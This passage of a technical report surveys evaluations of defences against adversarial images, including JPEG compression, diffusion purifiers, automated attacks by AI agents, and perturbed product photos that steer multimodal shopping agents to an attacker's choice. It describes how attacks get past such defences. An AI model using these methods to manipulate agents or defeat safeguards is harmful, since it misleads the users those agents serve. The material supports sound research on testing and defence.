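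One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer the network keeps only the largest outputs, a tenth of them in the version tested, and sets the rest to zero. Even a tiny change to the input alters which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and the slope at one point is almost useless for predicting the slope nearby. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the slopes over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each of 100 steps, applying the idea behind EOT to a defence that isn't itself random. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the version with adversarial training. As with thermometer encoding, adding the defence had removed almost all the benefit of adversarial training.

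Averaging is not enough if the attack optimises the wrong objective. Another of the thirteen defences adds noise to an image and rejects it if the scores for the different classes shift too much. Its designers reported a detection rate of 71.4% against PGD with EOT. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that these attacks were detectable because PGD makes the model far more confident than it is about ordinary images. They instead altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector then caught 17% of the attacks, and none once they added EOT.

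A third case is a classifier based on generative models, whose random output varied so much from run to run that it mislabelled unaltered test digits 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the model got it wrong. Averaging over more random draws would fix this, but each prediction would take more computation.

### A standard test and its blind spots

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. AutoAttack, from the same year, automates the part of the work that does not depend on the defence. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that have survived so far:

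- APGD-CE is PGD with a step size that adjusts itself when progress stalls. It raises cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
- APGD-DLR is the same search with a different loss, which compares the gaps between the model's class scores.
- FAB looks for the nearest point at which the label changes.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the picture and keeps the changes that help.

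The second loss guards against an accidental kind of masking. If a model gives three classes scores of 2, 1 and 0, multiplying them all by 100 doesn't change the predicted label. But the top probability is then so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, and the slope of the cross-entropy loss disappears. The second loss divides the gap between the top two scores by the gap between the first and third. This ratio is 1/2 before the multiplication and 100/200 after, so its slope doesn't disappear.

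Talluri notes that when Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to published models, robust accuracy often fell by more than ten percentage points. RobustBench ranks submitted models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It accepts only models that generally have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness, and run no optimisation loop when classifying. These rules make the ranking more reliable by excluding the three kinds of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues described, but they also leave many purifiers and random defences without a comparable score.

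An engineer can still run AutoAttack on such a defence, but the result may overstate its robustness. Three of the four attacks follow gradients. If the defence rounds its inputs, those three stall just as PGD did in the example above, leaving only Square Attack. If the defence is also random, Square Attack can no longer separate the effect of a patch from random variation in the model's output. AutoAttack can also overstate the robustness of an ordinary differentiable model. Talluri cites work on "imbalanced gradients", where one part of the loss dominates and steers the attack in the wrong direction. An attack designed for this problem did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

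### Letting AI agents do the breaking

A program that reads a defence's code and writes an attack for it would not share these blind spots. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark of AI agents that Talluri cites, measures progress towards such a program. Its selection process started with more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them to 211 varied defences with public code, most of which still would not run after a few hours' work. The final benchmark has 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 tidier ones from a self-study course. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if its attack brings the defence's accuracy below half of what it is on clean images.

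The agents worked through four stages: run the model, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step, then try many. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running and made 22 differentiable. A single step worked on 13 and many steps worked on 11. When a defence masked its gradients so that the agent could take steps but made no progress, the agent never found the fix. Old software was also an obstacle, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow.

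The final version, *AutoAdvExBench* by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), has the newest scores. The best combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the course versions, and Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. Even these mid-2025 figures weaken the claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, though some of the defences had published breaks that the models may have seen in training. However, giving the agent the published attack made little difference in the early version. Surviving does not show that the other 63% are robust, since many of the failures in the early version came from trouble with the code before any attack began.

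### Better measurements in 2026

Even a strong attack gives limited information about robustness if it is tested at only one budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that alters the label instead of testing a change of a given size. One set of results therefore gives robust accuracy at every budget. Suppose the smallest successful changes for five images, in brightness steps out of 255, are 1, 2, 9, 10 and 12 for model A, and 5, 6, 7, 7 and 9 for model B. At a budget of 8, A has 60% robust accuracy and B has 20%. At a budget of 4, A still has 60%, but B has 100%.

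The rankings of real models change with the perturbation budget. When Scionis and colleagues used budgets other than RobustBench's usual ones, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two under ℓ∞. They therefore rank each defence by how far its whole accuracy curve falls below the best accuracy that any defence in the set achieves at each budget.

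They also choose the attacks differently. From a large pool, they pick the combination that comes closest to the result of running every attack, within a limit on the number of passes through the model. They tested this on 13 defences not used to choose the attacks. Under ℓ2, with a limit of 4,000 passes, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of them, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes. Under ℓ∞, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on at most ten. The benchmark is still the best result from known attacks, so a defence that defeats the whole pool would look robust here too.

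In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) look for weak spots that don't show up in an average over test images. They choose a small share of the training images that are likely to lie near a boundary between classes, and give each of these "canaries" the wrong label that a reference model ranks as most plausible. After training, the auditor checks which wrong labels the model has learned, then looks for small changes to those canaries that make the model predict the true labels. With 1% of the training images used as canaries and Mądry-style adversarial training on CIFAR-10, an ordinary attack at 8/255 succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images, while the audit recovered the true label for 91.10% of the learned canaries.

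The gap is large, but the two figures measure different things. A canary's wrong label contradicts everything else the model has learned about similar pictures, so one would expect an attack to change the model's answer easily. The audit shows that adversarial training can leave some learned answers very fragile while overall accuracy hardly changes, but it doesn't show that 91% of ordinary images are at risk. The audit also requires retraining the model with altered data, so only developers can use it, not customers who buy a finished model.

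### Signs of a weak evaluation

Readers can often spot a failed attack from a paper's own figures. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make them suspicious:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
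- A much larger budget hardly increases the attacker's success.
- Accuracy stays above zero even when the budget is unlimited.

The last check works because an attacker with no limit can replace the picture with anything. Even an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, on pixel values from 0 to 1, lets the attacker turn every picture into the same flat grey. The model must then give them all one label, so with ten equally common classes it cannot get more than about 10% right. A paper that reports higher accuracy at this budget has used a broken attack. The generative classifier had shown a milder form of this symptom, since even attacks with very large budgets had not brought its accuracy to zero.

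The paper on thermometer encoding contained a clear warning sign. A black-box transfer attack, which used adversarial examples computed on another model, reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%. Passing this check is less informative than failing it, because transfer attacks are often weak. Tramèr and colleagues say that the best typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually cannot refute a claim of 50% accuracy or lower under attack.

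Other checks cover how thoroughly a paper runs its attacks and how it combines their results. The original evaluation of k-Winners-Take-All used attacks of only 20 to 40 steps without restarts, although restarts can often lower a model's accuracy by ten percentage points. If one attack fools the model on half the images and another fools it on the other half, each leaves 50% accuracy, but using both leaves 0%. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each image before averaging.

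A paper can pass all of this and still be wrong. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning signs in the paper on the noise-based detector, partly because it reported little beyond the detection rates.

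## JPEG compression, coarser pixels and added noise

The easiest defences to add are ordinary image operations, such as JPEG compression, that run before a picture reaches the model. Engineers hope the operation will destroy the attacker's small changes and leave everything the model needs. The basic versions require no retraining and no knowledge of the model, so the same few lines of code work with any image classifier. They are also fast. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (*SHIELD*, 2018) compressed 50,000 ImageNet photographs on a desktop computer in 107 seconds, or about two milliseconds each.

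### How the transformations work

JPEG stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, because people notice colour detail less. It then divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of fixed patterns, from broad gradients to fine checks. A frequency coefficient is the strength of one pattern in one block. JPEG divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number, which causes most of the loss of detail. The steps are larger for finer patterns and at lower quality settings.

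Suppose a coefficient is 43 and the step is 10:

| Attacker's change | Coefficient | Divided by 10 | Rounded | Value after decompression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 4.3 | 4 | 40 |
| +1.5 | 44.5 | 4.45 | 4 | 40 |
| +3 | 46 | 4.6 | 5 | 50 |

Rounding erases the change of 1.5 but turns the change of 3 into a change of 10. The value rounds up to 50 once it passes 45, so an attacker who knows the step size only has to add slightly more than 2.

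Rounding doesn't shrink changes on average either. If coefficients are spread evenly between rounding thresholds 10 apart, a change of 3 pushes three in ten of them over a threshold. Each of these moves by 10, so the average change is still 3. JPEG does better on fine patterns because it rounds their coefficients in large steps, and in ordinary photographs those coefficients are mostly close to zero. If the attacker raises one from 1 to 4, it still rounds to 0. Das and colleagues expected JPEG to work because attacks designed without JPEG in mind tend to put much of their change into fine patterns.

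Bit-depth reduction applies the same kind of rounding directly to pixel values. Three bits allow only eight levels, about 36 brightness steps apart. A value of 100 rounds to 109, even if the attacker first lowers it by 8. A value of 95 also rounds to 109, but if the attacker lowers it by 8 to 87, it rounds to 73.

Spatial smoothing makes each pixel more like its neighbours. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, and a Gaussian blur replaces it with a weighted average. Total variance minimisation keeps a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the simplest picture that fits them. Cropping a picture and enlarging the crop moves and rescales the perturbation. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, took 30 random crops of each picture, enlarged them and averaged the model's predictions, which requires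 running the model 30 times per picture.

Added noise leaves the perturbation in place. In the linear "cat or dog" model from the start of this report, random noise hardly changes the total, so it would not undo an attack. Noise can help only if the network is so far from linear that the attack depends on exact pixel values.

### The early claims

Guo and colleagues tested five transformations on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a standard classifier that gets 76% of unaltered pictures right. They reported that their best defence stopped 60% of grey-box attacks, which were made without knowledge of the transformation, and 90% of black-box attacks. The black-box attacks were transfer attacks, computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 and used against networks retrained on transformed pictures.

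The best results therefore came from retrained networks rather than from a transformation placed in front of an existing network. Without retraining, cropping left 40% to 60% of the attacked pictures correctly classified. Total variance minimisation and quilting, which rebuilds a picture from patches of clean ones, left 30% to 40%. With these three transformations, the retrained networks were 6 to 11 percentage points less accurate on clean pictures. Guo and colleagues also found that JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction gave weak protection once the attacker had the retrained network's weights.

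Guo and colleagues preferred total variance minimisation and quilting because both are random and hard to differentiate. They saw it as a weakness of adversarial training that an attacker can compute the model's gradients. The retest by Athalye and colleagues contradicted this reasoning. Adversarial training remained effective, while accuracy with the transformations fell to 0% under BPDA and EOT, which are techniques for attacking through non-differentiable and random steps.

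SHIELD compresses each block of a picture at a quality chosen at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80, so that an attacker cannot predict the rounding. Four copies of ResNet-50, each retrained on pictures compressed at one of these qualities, then vote on the label. Das and colleagues tested SHIELD against attackers who did not know about the compression. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet for SHIELD and for simpler transformations.

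| Defence | No attack | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | Repeated FGSM, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 9.8% | 10.3% | 7.5% |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 75.0% | 74.4% | 74.4% | 52.5% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 74.2% | 73.9% | 73.9% | 57.9% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 62.4% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 | 71.1% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 60.1% |
| SHIELD | 72.1% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 65.6% |

According to the paper's abstract, its methods eliminate up to 98% of grey-box attacks and 94% of black-box attacks. These percentages match the share of lost accuracy that plain JPEG and SHIELD recovered against DeepFool. But JPEG at quality 100, which hardly compresses the image, did as well as any other setting. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack make the smallest change they can, so their images land just across the decision boundary and almost any disturbance moves them back. The attack in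 the last column is a better test because it uses more of its perturbation budget. Stronger compression helped against that attack but reduced accuracy on clean images more.

### Attacks that allow for the compression

By then, Shin and Song had found a way to attack through JPEG. In *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* (2017), they put a smooth approximation of JPEG into the model they were attacking, so that gradients could pass through it. One such approximation adds the cube of the rounding error to the rounded number. In the example above, 4.3 rounds to 4 with an error of 0.3, so the approximation gives 4 + 0.3³ = 4.027. This is close to the true result, but the slope is 0.27 instead of 0, so PGD can follow it.

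Shin and Song also attacked several compression levels at once, and raised the success rate by up to 691 times. A ratio that large is possible only if the original attack succeeded less than 0.15% of the time, so it mainly reflects how poorly an unprepared attack does. Das and colleagues knew of this work but thought it unclear whether the attack would defeat SHIELD's random mixture of compression qualities.

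Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) retested SHIELD in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*. Five of the six researchers had helped develop it. The team used the smooth approximation, averaged over the four qualities and the four networks, and ran 20 steps of PGD on 1,000 images, targeting the label that SHIELD rated least likely.

| What the attacker had | Accuracy | Attacker's chosen label |
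|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% | – |
| Network design only | 38.1% | 0% |
| Network design and JPEG settings | 21.4% | 0% |
| Everything, including the weights | 1.7% | 64.3% |

The budget was 16/255, twice the largest FGSM budget in the original tests, which helps to explain why even the uninformed attacker did so much damage. The budget was the same for both attackers, so the drop from 38.1% to 1.7% is due to access to the weights. Attackers without the weights could cause wrong answers, but their success rate at producing a chosen answer was 0%. That limitation would stop someone who has to impersonate a particular person, though Cornelius and colleagues expected better transfer methods to raise the success rate.

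They also found that the original evaluation code mistakenly cropped the centre of each picture, a step normally used only in training. The attacks had not allowed for this crop, which contributed significantly to SHIELD's reported robustness.

Das and colleagues recommended combining compression with other defences. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) had already studied three such combinations in *Adversarial Example Defenses* and found that combining weak defences did not produce a strong one.

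### Compressors that invent realistic detail

Newer compressors use neural networks to encode and rebuild pictures, and some of these are harder to attack. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested several in front of ImageNet classifiers. One of them, Hyperprior, only masked gradients. ResNet-50 kept 78.8% accuracy behind Hyperprior under a white-box attack at 4/255, but replacing the compressor's gradients with random numbers made hardly any difference to the attack. When the team instead used gradients from a network trained to imitate Hyperprior, a form of BPDA, accuracy fell to 1.0%.

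CRDR, a compressor with adjustable realism, did better. At a high realism setting, it replaces detail lost in compression with plausible new detail, such as a new leaf texture for a tree. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on images passed through CRDR when the attacker uses CRDR's true gradients and a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Setting | No attack | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps | 400 steps |
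|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low realism | 46.1% | 16.2% | 9.4% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| High realism | 62.0% | 36.1% | 23.3% | 19.9% | 19.2% |

With JPEG, accuracy after 400 steps was 0.3%. Räber and colleagues give two reasons why realism helps. Ordinary compression leaves blocks and smears that were not in the classifier's training data, and these make the classifier easier to fool. Invented detail also hides what remains of the perturbation. They argue that masking does not explain the advantage of high realism, because the loss surface was about equally uneven at both settings. However, the surface was about six times as uneven as without CRDR, so masking may still account for some of the robustness at either setting.

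How CRDR compares with other defences depends on the number of attack steps. In the paper's ten-step comparison, CRDR kept 35.9% accuracy and an adversarially trained model by Engstrom and colleagues kept 33.2%. But Engstrom's model kept 27.6% in Croce and Hein's AutoAttack test, while CRDR fell to 19.2% under 400 steps of plain PGD. At 8/255, it fell to 6.5%. CRDR also makes classification take four times as long, so it is less convenient than JPEG, and it still doesn't match a good adversarially trained model.

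### Agents that read screenshots

AI agents that take screenshots as input and respond with clicks have made simple transformations relevant again. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, attacked agents that were choosing one of five products in a mock online shop. Their attack, PRAC, changes one product photograph by about 8/255 so that the model gives that photograph most of its attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the screenshot influences the answer. The attacker needs the model's parameters, which are public for all four models tested.

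An agent built on Qwen3-VL, an open model, chose the attacker's product 19.5% of the time without the attack, about what chance would give, and 93.3% with it. Seip and Hein then transformed the images:

| Transformation | Attacker's product chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 93.3% |
| Brightness lowered by 15 steps | 89.3% |
| Noise, typical size 2/255 | 83.5% |
| Noise, typical size 8/255 | 20.6% |
| Mild Gaussian blur | 58.1% |
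| Stronger Gaussian blur | 25.1% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 26.3% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 21.6% |

JPEG compression at quality 75 removed nearly all of the attack's effect. Lowering the brightness barely weakened the attack, although it changed each pixel value by nearly twice the attacker's budget. To counter the attack, a change to the image has to break up the perturbation's pattern, and a uniform shift leaves that pattern intact.

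Seip and Hein then optimised the photographs through a smooth approximation of JPEG. The attack's average success rate across all four models rose from 22.6% to 41.3%, and its rate on Qwen3-VL, the most favourable case for the attacker, rose from 21.6% to 53.3%. JPEG therefore still gave some protection against an attacker who knew the exact quality setting, at least in this one attempt. Seip and Hein conclude that JPEG is not a reliable defence, and warn that strong transformations may prevent an agent from reading small text.

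### When a transformation is worth having

JPEG compression is a worthwhile defence against people who run standard attack code on a public model and upload the result. In the SHIELD tests, compression at quality 80 lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points and undid most of the damage from the attacks. But many attackers have a reason to prepare for JPEG even if they know nothing about the defence, because websites often shrink and compress uploaded pictures.

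Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested perturbations built to survive compression, rescaling, noise and blur. Their budget of 64/255 was large enough for people to notice, although the products stayed recognisable. On 60 shop pages, the attack made an undefended Qwen3-VL agent choose the wrong product 61.7% of the time, so the agent was right at most 38.3% of the time. JPEG at quality 60 and three-bit colour each left it right 40.0% of the time, and moderate noise 33.8%. Each transformation had a clean cost of about three points, so in this test they cost roughly as much as they gained. When the attacker also optimised through the defence, accuracy with JPEG fell to 8.3%. (A purifier based on a diffusion model did much better on the same pages.)

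Strong compression helped more against smaller changes. In a second test, Lin and colleagues asked the model questions about text in photographs that an attacker had altered by up to 8/255. With JPEG at quality 20, accuracy was 66.9% against attacks prepared for qualities from 60 to 95. When they added an attack prepared for qualities down to 10, accuracy fell to 57.1%, still far above the undefended model's 22.8%. JPEG can therefore help a lot against small changes made by attackers unaware of the defence, but how much depends on the qualities those attackers have prepared for.

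Transfer attacks are also becoming more resistant to compression. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that JPEG reduced the average success of one recent attack on open image-reading models from 77.6% to 58.2%. The paper's own attack still succeeded 70.1% of the time after JPEG compression. The paper credits this to large-scale structure in the perturbation, which JPEG mostly preserves because it rounds broad patterns more finely than small details.

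A transformation is a poor main defence where attackers can study the system or retry failed attacks. An engineer who adds one should measure accuracy under attacks optimised through it, and check how much it reduces accuracy on the system's own unattacked inputs, especially those with small text. It may not be worth adding to a model that is already robust. Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of 11 leading RobustBench models, and it lowered the accuracy of every one.

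## Cleaning inputs with a diffusion model

The purifier that beat JPEG on Lin and colleagues' shop pages uses a diffusion model, the type of generative model behind many AI image generators. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, two purifiers in the 2018 retest, used earlier types of generative model. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model instead and called their purifier DiffPure. An engineer can put it in front of an existing classifier without retraining anything or knowing the attacker's norm.

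### How the cleaning works

A diffusion model learns from pictures with random noise added. Given a noisy picture, it estimates the noise, and subtracting part of this estimate gives a slightly cleaner picture. An image generator starts from pure noise and repeats this step until a new picture emerges. A purifier starts from the suspect picture instead:

1. It adds random noise up to a chosen level.
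2. The diffusion model removes the noise, in one step or in hundreds.
3. The classifier labels the result.
4. If a single answer is too unreliable, the system repeats the process with fresh noise and takes a vote. Each repetition is called a draw.

Adding the noise replaces the picture x with

xₜ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

where z is random noise of typical size 1, and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises. For CIFAR-10, DiffPure goes through 100 of the diffusion model's 1,000 noising steps, which makes a about 0.9. Pixel values run from −1 to 1 here, so a budget of 8/255 becomes about 0.06. If the attacker has raised a value from 0.50 to 0.56, the formula scales it to 0.53 instead of 0.47, and the noise then shifts it by about 0.32 up or down.

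The noise in each value is about five times as large as the attacker's change, but it would not stop the attack on its own. In the linear "cat or dog" model, the attack would still outweigh the noise by about ten to one. The denoising has to do the rest. The diffusion model's training pictures contained ordinary scenes and random noise but no adversarial patterns, so it tends to rebuild the scene and leave out the pattern. (Randomised smoothing can use the same two steps to obtain certificates.)

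The noise must be strong enough to destroy the adversarial pattern, but if it is too strong, it also erases the object, and the diffusion model may generate a different one. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 in *ADBM*. Increasing the number of noising steps from 100 to 150 raised DiffPure's accuracy under attack from 42.2% to 49.0%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.9%.

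Nie and colleagues proved that adding more noise to both attacked and clean pictures makes the two groups harder to tell apart. They also proved a limit on how far a purified picture can be from the clean original. Li and colleagues point out that this limit is always larger than the attacker's change, so it does not guarantee that the purifier removes any of that change.

### DiffPure's score from 2022 to 2024

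Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure beat the best adversarially trained models under AutoAttack, by up to 5.44 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 on ImageNet. The lead was up to 36 points against types of attack that those models had not been trained on. The tests were more careful than those of most earlier purifiers, because the attacks were designed to follow gradients through the whole defence.

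Gradients through DiffPure are hard to compute. The usual method, backpropagation, uses the intermediate results of every layer. DiffPure runs a network with tens of layers hundreds of times, which adds up to thousands of layers, so the memory needed to store these results grows with every denoising step. The gradients can also vanish or explode, and they differ from run to run.

Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which recalculates the intermediate images by solving the denoising equation in the opposite direction. The method is exact in theory, but a computer solves the equation in small approximate steps, so the recalculated images can drift from the real ones. The attack then uses slightly wrong gradients, and its failures make the defence look stronger than it is.

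Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a shortened copy of the purifier instead. The copy removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. They computed the attack on the copy and tested it on the real DiffPure. Under PGD with EOT (averaging over random runs), DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the shortened copy. The accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%.

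Lee and Kim also found that AutoAttack was a poor choice here. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points higher than under PGD with EOT.

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) introduced a way to backpropagate through the full purifier. The attack stores only the image after each denoising step, then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time and freeing its memory before the next. It also has a second objective, to push each partly denoised image away from its counterpart in the noising phase, which provides useful gradients in the middle of the computation as well as at the end. On CIFAR-10, DiffAttack lowered the robust accuracy of diffusion purifiers by over 20 points more than earlier attacks did, and on ImageNet by over 10 points more.

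Li and colleagues then combined the full gradient with much more computation. They ran 200 steps of PGD and averaged 20 random runs at each step. With 100 denoising steps per run, that means running the diffusion network 400,000 times for a single picture. Doubling the steps or the runs did not improve the attack any further. Their comparison of tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 shows how DiffPure's score depends on the gradient:

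| Test | Source of the gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Stand-in for the purifier | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened copy | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues | Full purifier | 45.83% |

The 51.13% differs from the 46.84% in Lee and Kim's comparison, so differences in set-up may account for a few percentage points in this table. The fall from 71% to 46% is too large to be explained this way.

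The new figures reversed DiffPure's lead over adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks. With a larger classifier, Li and colleagues measured accuracy under attack of 42.2% for a five-step DiffPure and 70.7% for the best adversarially trained model. But that model had trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, and under an ℓ2 budget of 1 its accuracy was 29.0%, compared with 60.8% for DiffPure. The claim that a purifier protects against a wider range of attacks was therefore better supported than the claim that it protects more strongly.

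### Randomness and the low-frequency attack

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) dispute the premise that a diffusion model moves an attacked picture back among the natural ones. They prove that an attack through the purifier effectively targets the diffusion model, so that the model's own output becomes adversarial. They blame the high early scores on inaccurate gradients and on tests that purify each picture only once.

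Purifying each picture only once is a poor test of a random defence. If an altered picture fools the classifier in 20% of runs, a test with one run will usually record a success for the defence, but an attacker who submits the picture ten times has an 89% chance of fooling the classifier at least once. A majority vote over 11 runs reduces the risk per submission from 20% to about 1%, but takes 11 times the computation. Voting helps only if most runs give the right answer. If a picture fools the classifier in 60% of runs, the majority vote will be wrong even more often.

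Randomness also makes the attacker's search harder. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that EOT can weaken an attack on a purifier, because different random draws may require different changes to the input and the average may work for none of them. Their attack concentrates on the vulnerable draws instead.

Yiming Liu and others argued in 2025 that a diffusion purifier's robustness comes mainly from randomness. If so, the attacker's uncertainty about the noise provides more of the protection than removing the perturbation does. Li and colleagues found some support for this in an experiment with 100 denoising steps, where DiffPure kept 45.83% accuracy when each step added a little fresh noise and 41.21% when none did. Both versions still added noise at the start, so the gap of under five points measures only part of what randomness contributes.

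*DiffBreak* also introduced an attack that exploits the weaknesses of diffusion models. It makes smooth, low-frequency changes across large areas of the picture and limits them by how similar the result looks to the original. Noise hides fine detail much more than broad shapes and shading, so a diffusion model is likely to preserve these changes. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) ran this attack on DiffPure with a newer diffusion model, and DiffPure's accuracy fell to 0.0%. They used only 64 images in each of three trials, but a result of zero leaves little room for sampling error. The result isn't directly comparable with the 45.83%, because the low-frequency attack does not have to stay within 8/255.

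### Purifying what a shopping agent sees

These tests all used classifiers, which give a whole picture one label. An AI agent that reads web pages has a harder task because its decision may depend on one photograph or a few words. Lin and colleagues studied this case with AgenticPure, a procedure for testing purifiers placed in front of an agent. On the shop pages from the JPEG tests, an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B had to pick the product named in the search box, while the attacker changed the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64/255.

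The main purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, adds extra noise to the areas the model attends to most. Its official version runs the diffusion network 200 times per draw, and Lin and colleagues built a version that runs it four times. They compared this four-step purifier with simple transformations, using only settings that reduced clean accuracy no more than the purifier did. Without this limit, a defence could look better just because its designers had accepted more errors on ordinary pages.

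To simulate attackers unaware of the defence, the researchers prepared eight perturbations per page and scored each defence on the one most effective against it. To simulate attackers who knew the defence, they optimised new perturbations on the page itself, with the defence included in the optimisation. The table gives the agent's accuracy on 60 attacked pages.

| Defence | Clean cost, points | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware |
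|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step purifier | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Four-step purifier, more noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Plain diffusion purifier, noise level 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise, typical size 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |

Sixty pages is a small sample, and the 95% interval for the 57.5% runs from 45% to 70%. The result for unaware attackers is better supported because it held on 273 new pages, where the four-step purifier kept 83.2% and the best simple transformation kept 44.0%. The gap was similar on an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

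The accuracy figures for informed attackers are upper bounds, and probably looser for the purifiers than for JPEG. An attack on a purifier has to follow gradients through every run of the diffusion network, and new noise changes those gradients at each step, whereas an attack on JPEG can use a simple approximation of the rounding. Lin and colleagues used 60 attack steps with two noise draws per step, while Li and colleagues needed 200 steps and 20 runs. When Lin and colleagues continued the attack to 180 steps on 20 pages and added a restart, accuracy fell by another 15 points for the plain purifier and 2.5 for the four-step one.

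In a second check, on ten pages, tripling the budget from 8/255 to 24/255 did not help the attacker against the four-step purifier, which is one of the warning signs from the 2018 retest. The attack did work at 128/255, where accuracy fell to 30%. The purifier's advantage over JPEG may therefore be real but smaller than the figures of 57.5% and 8.3% suggest.

The attention-based noise turned out not to matter. Without it, the four-step purifier kept 84.2% against unaware attackers, a difference well within the margin of error. A purifier called SSNI, which estimates how much noise each input needs, kept only 56.7%, while a fixed noise level with the same clean cost kept 75.0%. SSNI's estimate hardly changed when the attacker made smooth changes to a photograph, because these looked like normal content. What counted was the overall noise level:

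| Noise level | Clean cost, points | Accuracy, attacker unaware |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 | 81.7% |

At level 0.4 the purifier damaged the pages so much that accuracy fell even under attack.

### Small text and slow answers

Many diffusion models work only at a fixed size, so purifiers usually shrink each image to 256 by 256 pixels. This does little harm if one large object fills the picture, but it makes small text unreadable. Lin and colleagues tested this on TextVQA, a collection of questions about text in photographs. With no attacker present, shrinking the images before purifying them lowered accuracy by 35.7 points on the newer Qwen model and 58.8 points on the older one. Cutting each image into overlapping tiles and purifying them at full resolution reduced the loss to 4.0 points on the newer model.

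The 4.0-point drop also depended on a vote over 20 draws. When Lin and colleagues instead averaged the scores of four separate answers, the same purifier lowered performance on clean inputs by 10.8 points, because individual draws often garbled different words. An engineer who reads that a purifier causes only a small drop on clean inputs should therefore check how many draws each answer needed.

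Purifying an image with a diffusion model is much slower than JPEG compression, which takes only milliseconds. On an Nvidia H100 data-centre processor, the four-step purifier took 1.05 seconds per draw for a shop page. The 200-step version took 45.57 seconds, with no clear gain in accuracy. The agent used four draws per page, which takes about four seconds if they run one after another. A photograph with text took 1.41 seconds per draw, or about 28 seconds for 20 draws.

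Nie and colleagues had said that DiffPure was too slow for real-time use, but most of its denoising steps were unnecessary. Li and colleagues found that a single step, using a sampler that adds no fresh noise, gave 91.8% clean accuracy and 41.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was about the same with 100 steps. Attacking a purifier with fewer steps also takes less compute, so its evaluation is easier to trust.

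### Repairs and their evaluations

Li and colleagues tried to improve the diffusion model. DiffPure relies on a noisy attacked picture looking much like a noisy clean one, which is only roughly true at useful noise levels. Their version, ADBM, fine-tunes the model on attacked pictures so that it learns to go directly from a noisy attacked picture to the clean original. Under their own strong attack, the same test that had lowered DiffPure's score, robust accuracy rose modestly, from 42.2% to 47.7%.

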